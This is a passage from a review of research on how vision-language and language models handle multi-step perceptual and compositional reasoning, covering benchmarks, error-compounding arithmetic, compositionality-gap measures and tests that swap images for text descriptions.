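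Training made more difference, at least for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, but only when it targeted single skills. When Chae and colleagues trained the model on about 360,000 problems from an existing mathematics dataset, most of which have complex geometry diagrams, its score on the handmade single-skill problems went from 33% to 31%. Training it instead on the same number of single-skill problems raised that score to 45%, and raised its score on program-generated problems similar to the training data from 31% to 72%.

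The researchers also built a composite test of 1,000 questions. A program drew each diagram by applying randomly chosen construction rules, such as adding a triangle or a tangent line. Models had to say whether a statement about the diagram was true, or pick the correct description of the diagram. The questions need no calculation or proof. Nine models scored between 18% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

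A model that knew the answers to 66% of two-way questions and guessed the rest would score 83%. Many of the single-skill problems are harder to guess, so the 83% doesn't show that combined perception is easier than single skills. For the same reason, comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost by combining skills. The models did poorly on the composite test, and their single-skill scores partly explain why.

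### Following a trail across the image

*VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng, 2025) tests chained steps more directly. In its "Visual Scavenger Hunt", the image is a grid of coloured shapes, and a label on each shape names another colour and shape. The model might have to start at the blue square, follow the labels for four steps, and give the colour of the shape it reaches. Each step depends on the one before, as in a CLEVR chain, and the task has few other sources of error. With eleven colours, guessing scores about 9%.

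One evaluator on the research team got every hunt right. Of the twelve models, only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did significantly better than chance. Many of the others invented paths even on two-step hunts, and sometimes justified a correct colour with shapes that were not in the image. Their accuracy was about the same on hunts of two, three and four steps. If they had been following the steps and making occasional mistakes, their accuracy should have fallen on longer hunts, as o4-mini's did.

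To check that the labels were legible, Berman and Deng asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and o4-mini to read the top-left label in 20 images, and all three read every one. The hunt also requires finding a particular shape, such as the blue square, among many similar ones, which is harder than reading a label in a known corner. The label test is therefore not enough to confirm the usual account, in which models do single steps reliably but fail at chains of them. In the mistakes the researchers examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro had confused the shape it needed with a nearby one of similar colour, shape or label. When o4-mini tried to copy out a whole grid, it got the labels right but some of the shapes and colours wrong. So some of the multi-step failures were failures at a single step, which is harder when the model has to pick out one shape among many similar ones.

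The models also did not recover from mistakes. About 30% of the labels off the correct path name a shape that is not in the grid, so a model that reaches one cannot continue. A person in that position would suspect an earlier mistake and go back, but Berman and Deng saw no model do so.

The other two tests involve steps that are hard to put into words. In "Object Re-Identification", the first image shows an object made of two to six simple shapes. The second image shows the object moved, turned or resized as a whole, with extra shapes around it. Half the time, one of the object's parts has also shifted, and the model has to say whether the object is still the same. The human evaluator again scored 100%, but no model did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

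Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini improved by 12 to 17 points when the parts of the object did not touch, or when the object stayed in the same place, but they still scored more than 25 points below humans. Berman and Deng suggest that the models treat a connected object as a single unit and process its parts in less detail.

In "Circuit Connections", the model has to trace a wire from a numbered port to the component at its other end. Guessing scores about 14%, and the evaluator scored 99.5%. Nearly all the models did better when every wire had its own colour, which let them match the colours at the two ends without tracing the wire. When all the wires had the same colour, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 27%. Tracing a wire is one continuous act for a person and hardly counts as a multi-step question, but models did poorly at it even at their highest reasoning settings.

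### Tasks that take people longer

One explanation for results like these is that the models lack visual serial processing, the ability to examine parts of an image one after another, using what they see in each to guide the next look. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*. They measured how long people took on three kinds of task, treating longer reaction times as a sign of more serial processing, and predicted that models would do worst where people were slowest.

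In the geometry task, the model sees six figures, five of which follow the same rule, and must pick the odd one out. The task covers 37 rules, which take one to four geometric elements to construct. In the counting task, the model counts one to eight irregular shapes, which are either separate or overlapping, and either all one colour or each a different colour. In the third task, the model sees two letter-like figures at different angles and must decide whether they match or are mirror images.

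As predicted, average model accuracy correlated negatively with human reaction time, at −0.73 across the 37 geometry rules and −0.88 across rotation angles up to 90 degrees. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The two middle columns average GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL. The last column averages o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all trained to reason at length before answering.

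| Task | People | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out | 78.2 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 76.2 |
| Count separate shapes, one colour | 98.7 | 85.0 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Count separate shapes, own colours | 98.5 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Count overlapping shapes, one colour | 69.9 | 43.9 | 41.3 | 43.9 |
| Count overlapping shapes, own colours | 71.8 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 72.1 |
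| Match rotated figures | 79.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 58.1 |

The counting results fit the hypothesis best. Chain of thought and reasoning training helped most when a model could go through the shapes in writing, referring to them as "the green one" and "the purple one". Neither helped when the shapes overlapped and were all the same colour, so the model could not use colour to refer to each one.

Budny and colleagues also gave o3 tools for cropping and rotating images and tested it on 400 of the harder trials. It matched 88.8% of the rotated figures correctly, compared with 75.2% for people and 48.4% for reasoning models without tools on the same trials. It made no mistakes when counting eight separate shapes, but scored 10.0% when the eight shapes overlapped and were all one colour. Models that answered directly scored about the same on that task, while people scored 73.5%.

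That last result is hard to explain by a lack of serial processing alone. Overlapping shapes in one colour require more looks, but they are also harder to tell apart, and a model that never separates them gains nothing from looking longer. People slow down for both reasons, so reaction time does not distinguish between them. Human accuracy also fell from 99% to 70% when the one-colour shapes overlapped, so these trials were hard for people too. On the geometry rules, human and model accuracy correlated at 0.75. The study makes a good case that a lack of serial processing limits models on some tasks, particularly those where writing or tools removed the difficulty, but it does not establish that this explains all of the errors.

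The human participants had to answer quickly and scored 78% on the geometry task, barely above the reasoning models' 76%. They might have done much better with unlimited time. Berman and Deng's nearly perfect human baselines, by contrast, come from one person who knew the tasks well. The gap between models and people therefore depends heavily on which kind of baseline a study uses.

### The newest models

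The models in these three studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. Their successors are considerably better, but still uneven across abilities. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 perceptual abilities with 2,876 items. GPT-6-Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, came first outright in 11 abilities and tied for first in three more, but it scored below Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max on colour perception, supposedly one of the easy steps for VLMs.

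*HumanSightBench* tested eight models three times each before adding GPT-6-Astra. All eight failed the same 461 items (16%) in every run. The paper treats these shared failures as stronger evidence of a common limitation than errors confined to one model family. That is reasonable, although an item with a wrong or ambiguous answer key would produce the same pattern. The difficult abilities span grounding, reading text, tracking and spatial understanding.

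*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how dependably models answer questions that people find easy. Its 544 prompts, some with images and some with text only, are grouped into families of one question and three close variants. The variants change such things as the wording, the objects or the layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The researchers chose questions that are simple to explain and surprising for a leading model to get wrong, so the error rates are not typical of easy questions in general.

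The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. They also produced at least one right answer within four tries for every family. When scoring required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the model that scored 92.4% as GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

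Much of the leading models' drop from about 97% on a single try to 86% on consistency comes from how consistency is scored. By the usual convention, a score of this type requires four successes out of four. A model that succeeds 97% of the time would succeed on all four of four independent tries about 89% of the time, so the leading models are only slightly less consistent than their single-try scores would predict. The drop still matters to anyone who relies on a model to do the same easy task repeatedly. GQA's consistency score instead measures whether a model's answers to logically linked questions about one image agree.

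Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' results, and extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. These results can't confirm that most of the remaining errors come from single steps rather than from combining them, because the benchmark sorts its questions by subject, such as counting objects or identifying colours, and not by the number of steps they take. One counting question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. A model has to find the mugs, keep those in the foreground, check each one for steam and count the rest. A colour question asks for the colour of the third letter of every word in a neon sign, in order. Both questions are compositional in CLEVR's terms, and a wrong answer to either could come from a misread detail or from a mistake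 in the sequence of steps.

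## How far should accuracy fall when steps are combined?

A model that sometimes makes mistakes on single steps will make more mistakes on questions that need many steps, even if it has no trouble combining the steps. To tell whether combining steps is a problem, we therefore need to know how far accuracy would fall from single-step mistakes alone.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose a question takes k steps and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The model then completes all k steps with probability p^k. If p is 0.95, that is 77% for five steps and 54% for twelve.

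A model that gets a step wrong can still guess the final answer. If its guesses are right with probability g, its accuracy is p^k + (1 − p^k) × g. On a yes/no question g is one half, so the 77% becomes 89%. On a question with eight possible colours g is one eighth, so it becomes only 80%. The same step errors therefore reduce accuracy much more on colour questions than on yes/no questions.

Single-step scores include lucky guesses too. A model that scores 95% on single-step yes/no questions may be working out 90% of the answers and guessing the rest. It would then get all five steps of a five-step question right 59% of the time, and guessing yes or no when a step fails would raise its accuracy to 80%. The same calculation with the raw 95% predicts 89%, so readers who use the raw score will expect too small a fall and may mistake the difference for a weakness in combining steps.

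### When errors are not independent

Two assumptions behind this formula can fail for questions about images. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which applies the formula to written reasoning, assumes that errors at consecutive steps are independent, given everything that came before. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds the assumption that a model solves each part as often within the combined problem as when that part is asked alone.

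Steps tend to fail together when the image causes the errors. Several may fail on a dark or crowded image and all succeed on a clear one. If each step is 95% reliable, then at one extreme every step fails on the same 5% of images, and accuracy stays at 95% however many steps there are. At the other extreme, no two errors fall on the same question, and each extra step lowers accuracy by five percentage points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each step is 95% reliable. Only the fourth column includes guessing.

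| Steps | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Independent errors, then a yes/no guess | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 75 | 77 | 89 | 95 |
| 12 | 40 | 54 | 77 | 95 |

Shortcuts also push accuracy above what the product rule predicts. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) tested a language model that read one paragraph at a time on questions meant to require combining several paragraphs. The model still scored 67 out of 100 on F1, a measure of how well the words of an answer match the correct one. Shortcuts may also explain why the best system in the original CLEVR study scored about as well on questions with two spatial relations as on questions with one. Effective question size was an attempt to account for such shortcuts.

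Errors can also cancel. When asked whether there are as many cubes as spheres, a model that overlooks one of each will still answer correctly. Because of all these effects, a model can match the product rule's prediction and still be bad at combining steps.

Accuracy can fall below the product rule if the steps tend to fail on different questions, but no lower than the value in the second column of the table. Five steps that are each 95% reliable cannot produce a score under 75%. A lower score means at least one step fails more often inside the long question than alone. This conclusion holds only if the single-step test used the same steps on the same images, with the same grading.

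Text-only models can fall below even this limit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small language models on 20 two-step questions, such as one about the capital of Hamlet's country. When the steps were asked separately, each model answered at least 19 of the first steps and all 20 of the second steps correctly. Each model therefore got both steps right for at least 19 questions, but it answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly as they were first worded. A typical mistake was to stop after the first step and answer "Denmark". Twenty questions is a small sample, but correlation between the separate errors cannot explain a drop this large.

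*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) uses the product rule as its baseline. Its test set has 1,200 pairs of school arithmetic problems in which the answer to the first supplies a number for the second. A model's reasoning gap is its accuracy on the pairs minus S1 × S2, where S1 and S2 are its accuracies on the first and second sets of problems separately. Independence between steps is more plausible here than in visual question answering, because the two problems are linked only by that number, whereas all the steps of a visual question share a picture.

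Most of the models fell below the baseline, even though they wrote out their reasoning. Cheaper models had gaps 2 to 12 times as large as those of more expensive models in the same family, despite similar scores on the separate problems. Hosseini and colleagues found that some models solved the first problem less often when the second was also in the prompt. Some also failed the second problem after solving the first. An unrelated first problem did little harm, so the models' difficulty came partly from using an earlier result, not just from reading a longer prompt.

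### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues proposed a more direct measure in 2022, the compositionality gap. Among questions whose parts a model answers correctly when they are asked separately, the gap is the share that the model still gets wrong as a whole. In the GPT-3 family, the gap was roughly 40% on two-step factual questions and did not shrink as models grew.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models and more varied tasks, including facts, arithmetic and translation. In one task, the model is given a book and must answer with its author's year of birth. The models saw ten worked examples before each question. The table shows the gap on four of the tasks, with 100 questions each.

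| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped, but with diminishing returns, and Llama 3 did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Across 18 tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's success on the separate steps did not correlate with its success on the combined questions, although the product rule would predict a strong correlation.

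Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for the intermediate result inside the network. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director's name. The model seems to have learned some combinations as single associations, so a correct answer to a two-step question may involve only one step.

The gap can overstate how much trouble a model has combining steps. A model that answers each of two parts correctly 90% of the time can easily get both right when they are tested separately. If its errors are independent, it will still get at least one part wrong 19% of the time when it has to answer them again within the combined question. Those failures count towards the gap even though combining the steps didn't cause them. Testing each part several times reduces this problem.

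Grading errors inflate the gap too. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found a composition gap in 33% to 48% of families of mathematics problems, depending on the model. A review by another language model attributed 22% to 29% of those cases to grading or format errors, such as a correct answer that the grading program could not parse. Removing them left a gap in 24% to 37% of the families.

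### Right answers with wrong parts

The compositionality gap covers only questions whose parts the model gets right. For images, it is just as useful to know how often a model answers the whole question correctly but gets a part wrong. *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the VQA-Introspect dataset to measure this. Workers took questions that require some knowledge or inference about a photograph, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and wrote the perception questions needed to answer them, such as whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. The dataset has about 238,000 of these sub-questions.

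They tested Pythia, a leading system from 2018. The table shows how often each combination of answers occurred, in percent.

| | Sub-question right | Sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Main question right | 50.1 | 19.7 |
| Main question wrong | 17.4 | 12.8 |

When Pythia answered a main question correctly, it got the paired sub-question wrong 28% of the time. The table also shows that the two answers depended little on each other. Pythia answered 74% of main questions correctly when it got the sub-question right, and 61% when it got the sub-question wrong. People who saw neither the image nor the sub-questions answered 52% of the main questions correctly, because the likely answer to many of them is obvious.

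A mismatch does not prove that Pythia used a shortcut. It might base its answer about ripeness on black spots instead of colour, or detect that the bananas are yellow but misinterpret the sub-question. People who saw only the sub-questions and their answers could answer 89% of the main questions, so the sub-questions usually carry enough information, though that information is not always necessary.

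Pythia's consistency rose from 72% to 77% after extra training on the sub-questions, with a method that encouraged it to use the same image regions for each main question and its sub-questions. Its accuracy on the main questions rose only from 69.6% to 69.9%. This suggests that Pythia was not using its answers to the sub-questions to answer the main questions, since improving the former barely helped.

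Video questions allow a finer breakdown. Gandhi, Gul and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering*, used the functional programs behind 2.3 million questions to split each one into a graph of sub-questions, with about 11 per graph. In this dataset, AGQA-Decomp, "Is a person holding a doorway?" splits into whether there is a person, whether the person is holding something, and whether there is a doorway. The researchers defined four measures:

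- Compositional accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it has answered all their immediate sub-questions correctly.
- "Right for the wrong reasons" is the share it gets right when it has answered at least one of those sub-questions wrongly.
- Delta is the second share minus the first. It should be clearly negative if the model relies on the parts.
- Internal consistency is the share of logical rules that its answers satisfy, averaged over the rules. If it says that a person is holding a cup and touching a dish, it must also say yes to each part.

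Internal consistency is easy to compute because it requires only the model's answers, not an answer key. But this also makes it easy to misread, since a model that says "no" to everything satisfies many of the rules. In all three video systems tested, more consistent sets of answers were less accurate on average, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.53.

Compositional accuracy can mislead in the same way. One system, HME, scored 96% on questions that join two conditions with "and" when it had the parts right. But it scored only 42% on those where the correct answer was "yes", so most of its success came from answering "no" by default. Another system, HCRN, scored 91% when the answer was "yes" and 85% when it was "no", which is much better evidence that it could combine the two conditions. On questions about whether two things are the same, HCRN scored at chance level, with 48% when it had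 the parts right and 52% when it had a part wrong.

These were specialised systems older than today's VLMs, and they also did poorly on the individual steps. When asked whether an object appears in the video, they scored 45% to 47%, below the 50% they would have scored by always giving the same answer. Human annotators accepted only 84% of the answers in the answer key, which also limits what the measures can show. The method is more useful today than the scores, because the same kind of graph could be built for any dataset with functional programs, including CLEVR and GQA.

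### The parts of a caption, alone and together

*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi et al., 2026) applies the comparison of parts and wholes to current VLMs. Its test, SCoDA (Structured Compositional Diagnostics and Analysis), pairs 24,600 full captions of photographs with 152,000 short captions that each test a single element (an object, attribute or relation). Each full caption contains 2 to 12 elements.

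For each element, the researchers made the same substitution in both versions. If a caption mentions a dark brown sofa in a living room, one test replaces "sofa" with "chair" in the full caption. The matching test makes the model choose between two short captions, one saying only that there is a sofa and the other that there is a chair. The researchers also removed items until three programs given only the text did no better than chance.

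Let c be a full caption with N elements, and let s(I, c) be the score a model gives to the match between image I and caption c. Let c̃ᵢ be the full caption with element i replaced, dᵢ the short caption for that element, and d̃ᵢ the short caption with the same replacement. Then:

- The composed score of c is the share of its N elements for which s(I, c) > s(I, c̃ᵢ).
- The decomposed score of c is the share for which s(I, dᵢ) > s(I, d̃ᵢ).
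- Recognition, Rec, is the average decomposed score over all captions, and Comp is the average composed score.
- The integration gap is Δ = 1 − Comp/Rec, the fraction of recognition that the model loses in the full caption.

This design keeps accumulated errors from affecting the measured gap. A model that recognizes 90% of elements, both alone and in full captions, has a gap of zero at any caption length. If the test required every element of a caption to be right, the same model would succeed on only 59% of five-element captions, assuming independent errors, and the drop would look like a failure to combine elements.

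The table gives results for 8 of the 15 models, in percent. The first three are dual encoders, BLIP processes image and text together to score their match, and the last four generate text. A negative gap means the full caption helped.

| Model | Recognition | Integration gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 69.5 | 2.28 |
| CE-CLIP | 72.6 | 3.72 |
| PE-CLIP | 75.7 | −1.02 |
| BLIP | 80.7 | 0.70 |
| Gemma3-12B | 86.1 | 1.75 |
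| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.4 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 90.4 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 89.8 | 0.18 |

The generative models recognize far more elements than the dual encoders, and their recognition is close to the 94% that people scored on a sample of the same items. They also lose very little accuracy in full captions, and Qwen3-VL-8B's gap is too small to distinguish from zero. As captions grew longer, gaps widened for most of the dual encoders but stayed fairly stable for the generative models.

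CE-CLIP shows why a single benchmark score can mislead. It is a version of CLIP-B/32 with extra training on wrong captions that deliberately resemble the correct ones, and it improved on the SugarCrepe caption test by 5.9 points, more than any other version in the study. Its recognition of individual elements rose by 3.1 points, but its integration gap widened from 2.28% to 3.72%, meaning it became slightly worse at keeping those elements apart in a full caption.

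Longer captions still caused trouble in a stricter test, in which the model had to pick the true caption from five. The four wrong captions all changed the same type of element. Gandhi and colleagues used 82,200 of these items to estimate how accuracy changed with each added object, attribute or relation, while holding the other two counts constant. They used a linear regression for each type t:

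accuracy on t = α + β₁ × objects + β₂ × attributes + β₃ × relations + error

Accuracy on a given type of element, such as objects or attributes, fell mainly when the caption contained more elements of that type, an effect the researchers call self-load. All 105 estimates of this effect were negative, and 96 were statistically significant. In the generative models, each extra attribute lowered accuracy on attributes by 3 to 6 points, and each extra object lowered accuracy on objects by 1 to 3 points. Adding elements of another type usually had little effect and sometimes helped. The main exception was that extra objects often lowered accuracy on relations.

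One possible explanation is that similar elements become harder to tell apart in the model's representation of the text. In CLIP-B/32, adding an attribute reduced the distance between the right caption and one with a wrong attribute by 9.9%, while adding an object reduced it by 6.2%. Seven other dual encoders showed the same pattern. The researchers could not run this test on the generative models, which have no single representation of a caption to compare, so the cause of self-load in those models remains unknown.

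These results apply only partly to questions. They make it less likely that current VLMs fail multi-step questions because the length of a description alone stops them from recognizing its elements. But matching a caption requires no intermediate results, so VLMs could show small gaps on SCoDA and still be much worse at questions that require computing them. Self-load may matter more for questions, because many CLEVR questions use several colours or shapes to identify different objects. The caption results can't be used to estimate the size of its effect on questions, though, because choosing among five captions is a different task.

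### The same problem without images

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for composition errors in text-only language models. Their questions are about the dates and order of historical events, for example which of several events happened between two others. Depth, the number of facts a question needs, ranges from 2 to 11.

To rule out errors caused by unstable knowledge, the study counted a question only if the model answered questions about every necessary fact correctly across several wordings and also answered each sub-question correctly on its own. The residual failure rate is the share of these questions that the model still gets wrong. Adding the check on facts to the sub-question check lowered failure rates by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points overall, so unstable knowledge explains a modest part of the usual gap.

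Three models with similar knowledge had very different failure rates at depth two. The last column shows results from a separate test of 360 short-chain questions, which used facts that several of the models knew reliably.

| Model | Facts answered stably | Failures at depth two | Failures on 360 short-chain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0% of 17 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 12% of 25 | 10.8% |
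| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88.0% | 47% of 19 | 16.4% |

The 47-point spread at depth two comes from very few questions, and it shrinks to 16 points in the larger test. Qwen3-8B still did best there, so models with similar factual knowledge seem to differ in how well they use it.

All the models did badly on longer questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failure rate rose from 12% at depth two to 70% at depth four and 81% at depth eight. The type of question also mattered. With four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38% of questions about which event came after another, but 93% of those that required putting all the events in order. A full ordering requires more comparisons and is harder to guess.

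Training can improve a model's ability to combine facts without adding to its knowledge. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two and four facts, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Its failure rate on questions with four facts fell from 70% to 24%, while its knowledge of the facts barely changed. On questions with eight facts, which it had not trained on, its failure rate fell only from 81% to 74%.

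These failures are broader than the composition failures defined by Wang and colleagues. The two checks show that a model knows the facts, but not that it can put them in order. When the researchers wrote invented facts about kinship, positions and numbers into the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases, and it failed the main question in most of those 36. The paper gives the failure rate as 88.9%, although its figures for each question type add up to 28 of 36, or 78%. Under Wang and colleagues' scheme, a wrong answer from correct facts counts as a solving failure.

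The standard prompt allowed one to four sentences of written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it corrected 13 of 18 failures at depth four, 7 of 10 at depth six and 3 of 4 at depth eight, so most of these failures did not come from a permanent inability to combine the facts.

The reported failure rates are probably too high. The researchers separately reviewed 251 failures and judged that 28% were scoring or format errors. The automatic grader also rejected many correct answers. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it accepted only 24% of the Qwen2.5 answers that a person judged correct, compared with 72% for DeepHermes. Comparisons between models are therefore less certain than the table suggests. Even so, most of the reviewed failures were real mistakes, such as putting known dates in the wrong order. A VLM contains a similar kind of language model, so it could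 make similar mistakes even after reading an image perfectly.

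## Does replacing the image with a correct description remove the errors?

Researchers can use a text-replacement test to find out whether a VLM's errors come from reading the image or from reasoning about it. The model answers the same question twice, once from the image and once from a correct written description, such as the earlier table of eight objects. If it fails only with the image, the problem is in getting the facts from the image, and if it fails with both, the problem is in its reasoning.

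A model that answers wrongly from the table may also have misread the image. *Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) therefore describes a test that is run in two ways. In the first, a stronger model describes the image and the tested model does the reasoning. The share of errors that disappear is the "perceptual headroom". In the second, the roles are reversed, and the share that disappear is the "reasoning headroom". An error that involves both perception and reasoning could remain in both versions.

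### What else changes when text replaces an image

A description can supply part of what the model would otherwise have to work out from the image. Even the plain table lists eight separate objects, each with its correct colour and its position in numbers. A model that succeeds with the table but not with the image may therefore see colours and shapes correctly and still need help with grounding.

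*NL-Eye* (2024) tests whether models can infer plausible explanations from pictures. It suggests that descriptions written by the models themselves either left out necessary detail or included so much that reasoning became harder.

The most serious weakness of replacing the image with a description is that models may behave differently when they receive text instead of an image. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave models written problems either as text or as a picture of that text. The table shows the percentage of school arithmetic problems that two models solved.

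| What the model received | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and instruction as text | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Problem as a picture, instruction as text | 4.5 | 39.6 |
| Problem and instruction as a picture | 94.9 | 30.7 |
| The model's own transcription of the picture | 96.1 | 94.8 |

Both models could read the pictures, since they solved about 95% of the problems after copying out the words. The gap arose mainly because most models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when given pictures instead of text, and skipped the working. A researcher who compared only text and picture scores could easily have mistaken this for an inability to read the pictures. Sun and colleagues studied pictures of text, not scenes, so their result shows a flaw in the test but does not explain failures on CLEVR or photographs.

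Models sometimes do better with images than with text. GPT-5.2 answered 77% of questions about scientific articles correctly from images of the pages and 52% from the extracted text. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) also compares text with images of text, and the drop in score with images ranges from 31 points for one weak model to 0.3 for MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a stronger recent one.

Models lose accuracy more consistently when the images show things rather than words. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing words in a problem with matching pictures lowered every model's accuracy, by 13.5 points for one picture and about 20 for several. *SEAM* (2025) compared equivalent problems presented as text and as images, and found that models often do worse with the images. Different models also agreed with each other less often on the image versions.

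### Rules in grids of photographs

*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that the errors come from perception. The benchmark uses photographs and has three levels. Every question has four answer options, so guessing scores 25%.

At the first level, the model has to complete a picture. It picks the patch that belongs in the blank part of a photograph, or the full view that matches a mostly covered street scene. The second level uses a three-by-three grid with one photograph missing. A single attribute (colour, number of objects or orientation) follows a rule along each row, and the model must choose the photograph that fits. For example, every row might contain one red, one green and one blue object. At the third level, several attributes follow rules at once. The rules may be independent, or one attribute may determine another, so that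 a certain colour always appears with a certain number of objects.

For the second and third levels, the researchers also wrote out each grid in words, with cells such as "3 blue globes", and gave the answer options as text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and input | Completion | One attribute | Several attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, images | 33.3 | 62.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, images | 30.6 | 47.3 | 30.6 |
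| GPT-5, images | 31.1 | 49.8 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5, text | not tested | 85.0 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1, text | not tested | 43.6 | 57.8 |

Five people averaged about 91% on the completion tasks, while all the models scored close to chance. On the grids, GPT-5 scored 35 points higher with text than with images when one attribute mattered, and 32 points higher when several did. Malagurski Törtei and colleagues concluded that the models' main limitation is turning images into symbols, not logical inference.

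To test perception more directly, the researchers showed models one cell at a time. GPT-5 identified the colour correctly 97.6% of the time, the number of objects 94.2% and the orientation 49.6%. The colour score overstates GPT-5's accuracy, because the researchers had used GPT-5 to check the colour labels and discarded images where it disagreed with them. Orientation is clearly a perceptual problem, as GPT-5 scored only 22% on grids where every object in a row simply faces the same way.

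Miscounting may also explain much of GPT-5's trouble with counting rules, on which it scored between 24% and 61%. GPT-5 counts single cells correctly 94.2% of the time. If its errors are independent, it counts all eight visible cells correctly only 62% of the time, and it still has to read the four options. Some rules, however, require reading only part of the grid.

Perceptual errors do not explain all of the failures. With images, GPT-5 scored 88% when each row had three different colours but 51% when two colours matched and one differed. The model has to read colours in both cases, so the 37-point difference probably comes largely from difficulty working out the rule. When correct descriptions replaced the images, GPT-5 still failed a third of the grids with several attributes.

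GPT-5 scored 19 points lower with several attributes than with one when given text, and 15 points lower when given images, so the extra difficulty does not depend on the input being an image. The image score could not have fallen much further, since it was only nine points above guessing. GPT-4.1 did better from text with several attributes than with one, which suggests that the levels also differ in ways other than the number of attributes.

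The text version also helped with more than perception. A description such as "3 blue globes" names only the attributes that the rules can involve, whereas a photograph also shows the background, lighting and other details. Some of GPT-5's gain may have come from having the relevant facts selected for it.

### ARC-style puzzles, one picture at a time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued that VLMs' ARC scores, often treated as a measure of reasoning, were limited more by perception. They pointed out that people also struggle with the puzzles when the grids appear as rows of numbers.

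The test used a two-stage procedure on three similar datasets. In the perception stage, a model described each image separately, so its descriptions could not contain hints about how the images were related. In the reasoning stage, a model received the descriptions and the original images and tried to solve the puzzle. Mini-ARC has smaller grids than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the model has to work out which concept one group of drawings shares and another group lacks. In ACRE, it has to work out which objects make a board light up. The table gives success rates in percent when the same model performs both stages.

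| Dataset | Model | Images only | Images and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

Better descriptions helped far more. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions on ACRE and LLaVA-1.5 did the reasoning, the success rate rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. The weaker model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it had good descriptions, which is the idea behind modular systems that separate perception from reasoning.

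The researchers also classified the errors by reading the models' written reasoning. Of the 120 sampled errors that the models made from images alone, 103 were perceptual. The researchers assigned each error to the earliest step that went wrong, which favours that result because perception comes first. A model that misread a grid and would also have chosen the wrong rule counts only as a perceptual failure. When descriptions were available, perceptual errors on the Mini-ARC sample fell from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13, probably in part because perceptual errors had hidden some of them.

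The same-model tests don't establish that better perception produced the whole gain, although Wang, Huang and colleagues attributed all of it to perception. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions as well as answering from them. If it could describe a grid correctly when it saw it alone, it could extract those facts from the image. When it saw all the images together, it may have failed to extract them, or extracted them and not used them. The descriptions also gave it written intermediate results to work from, and the prompts told it which features to look for.

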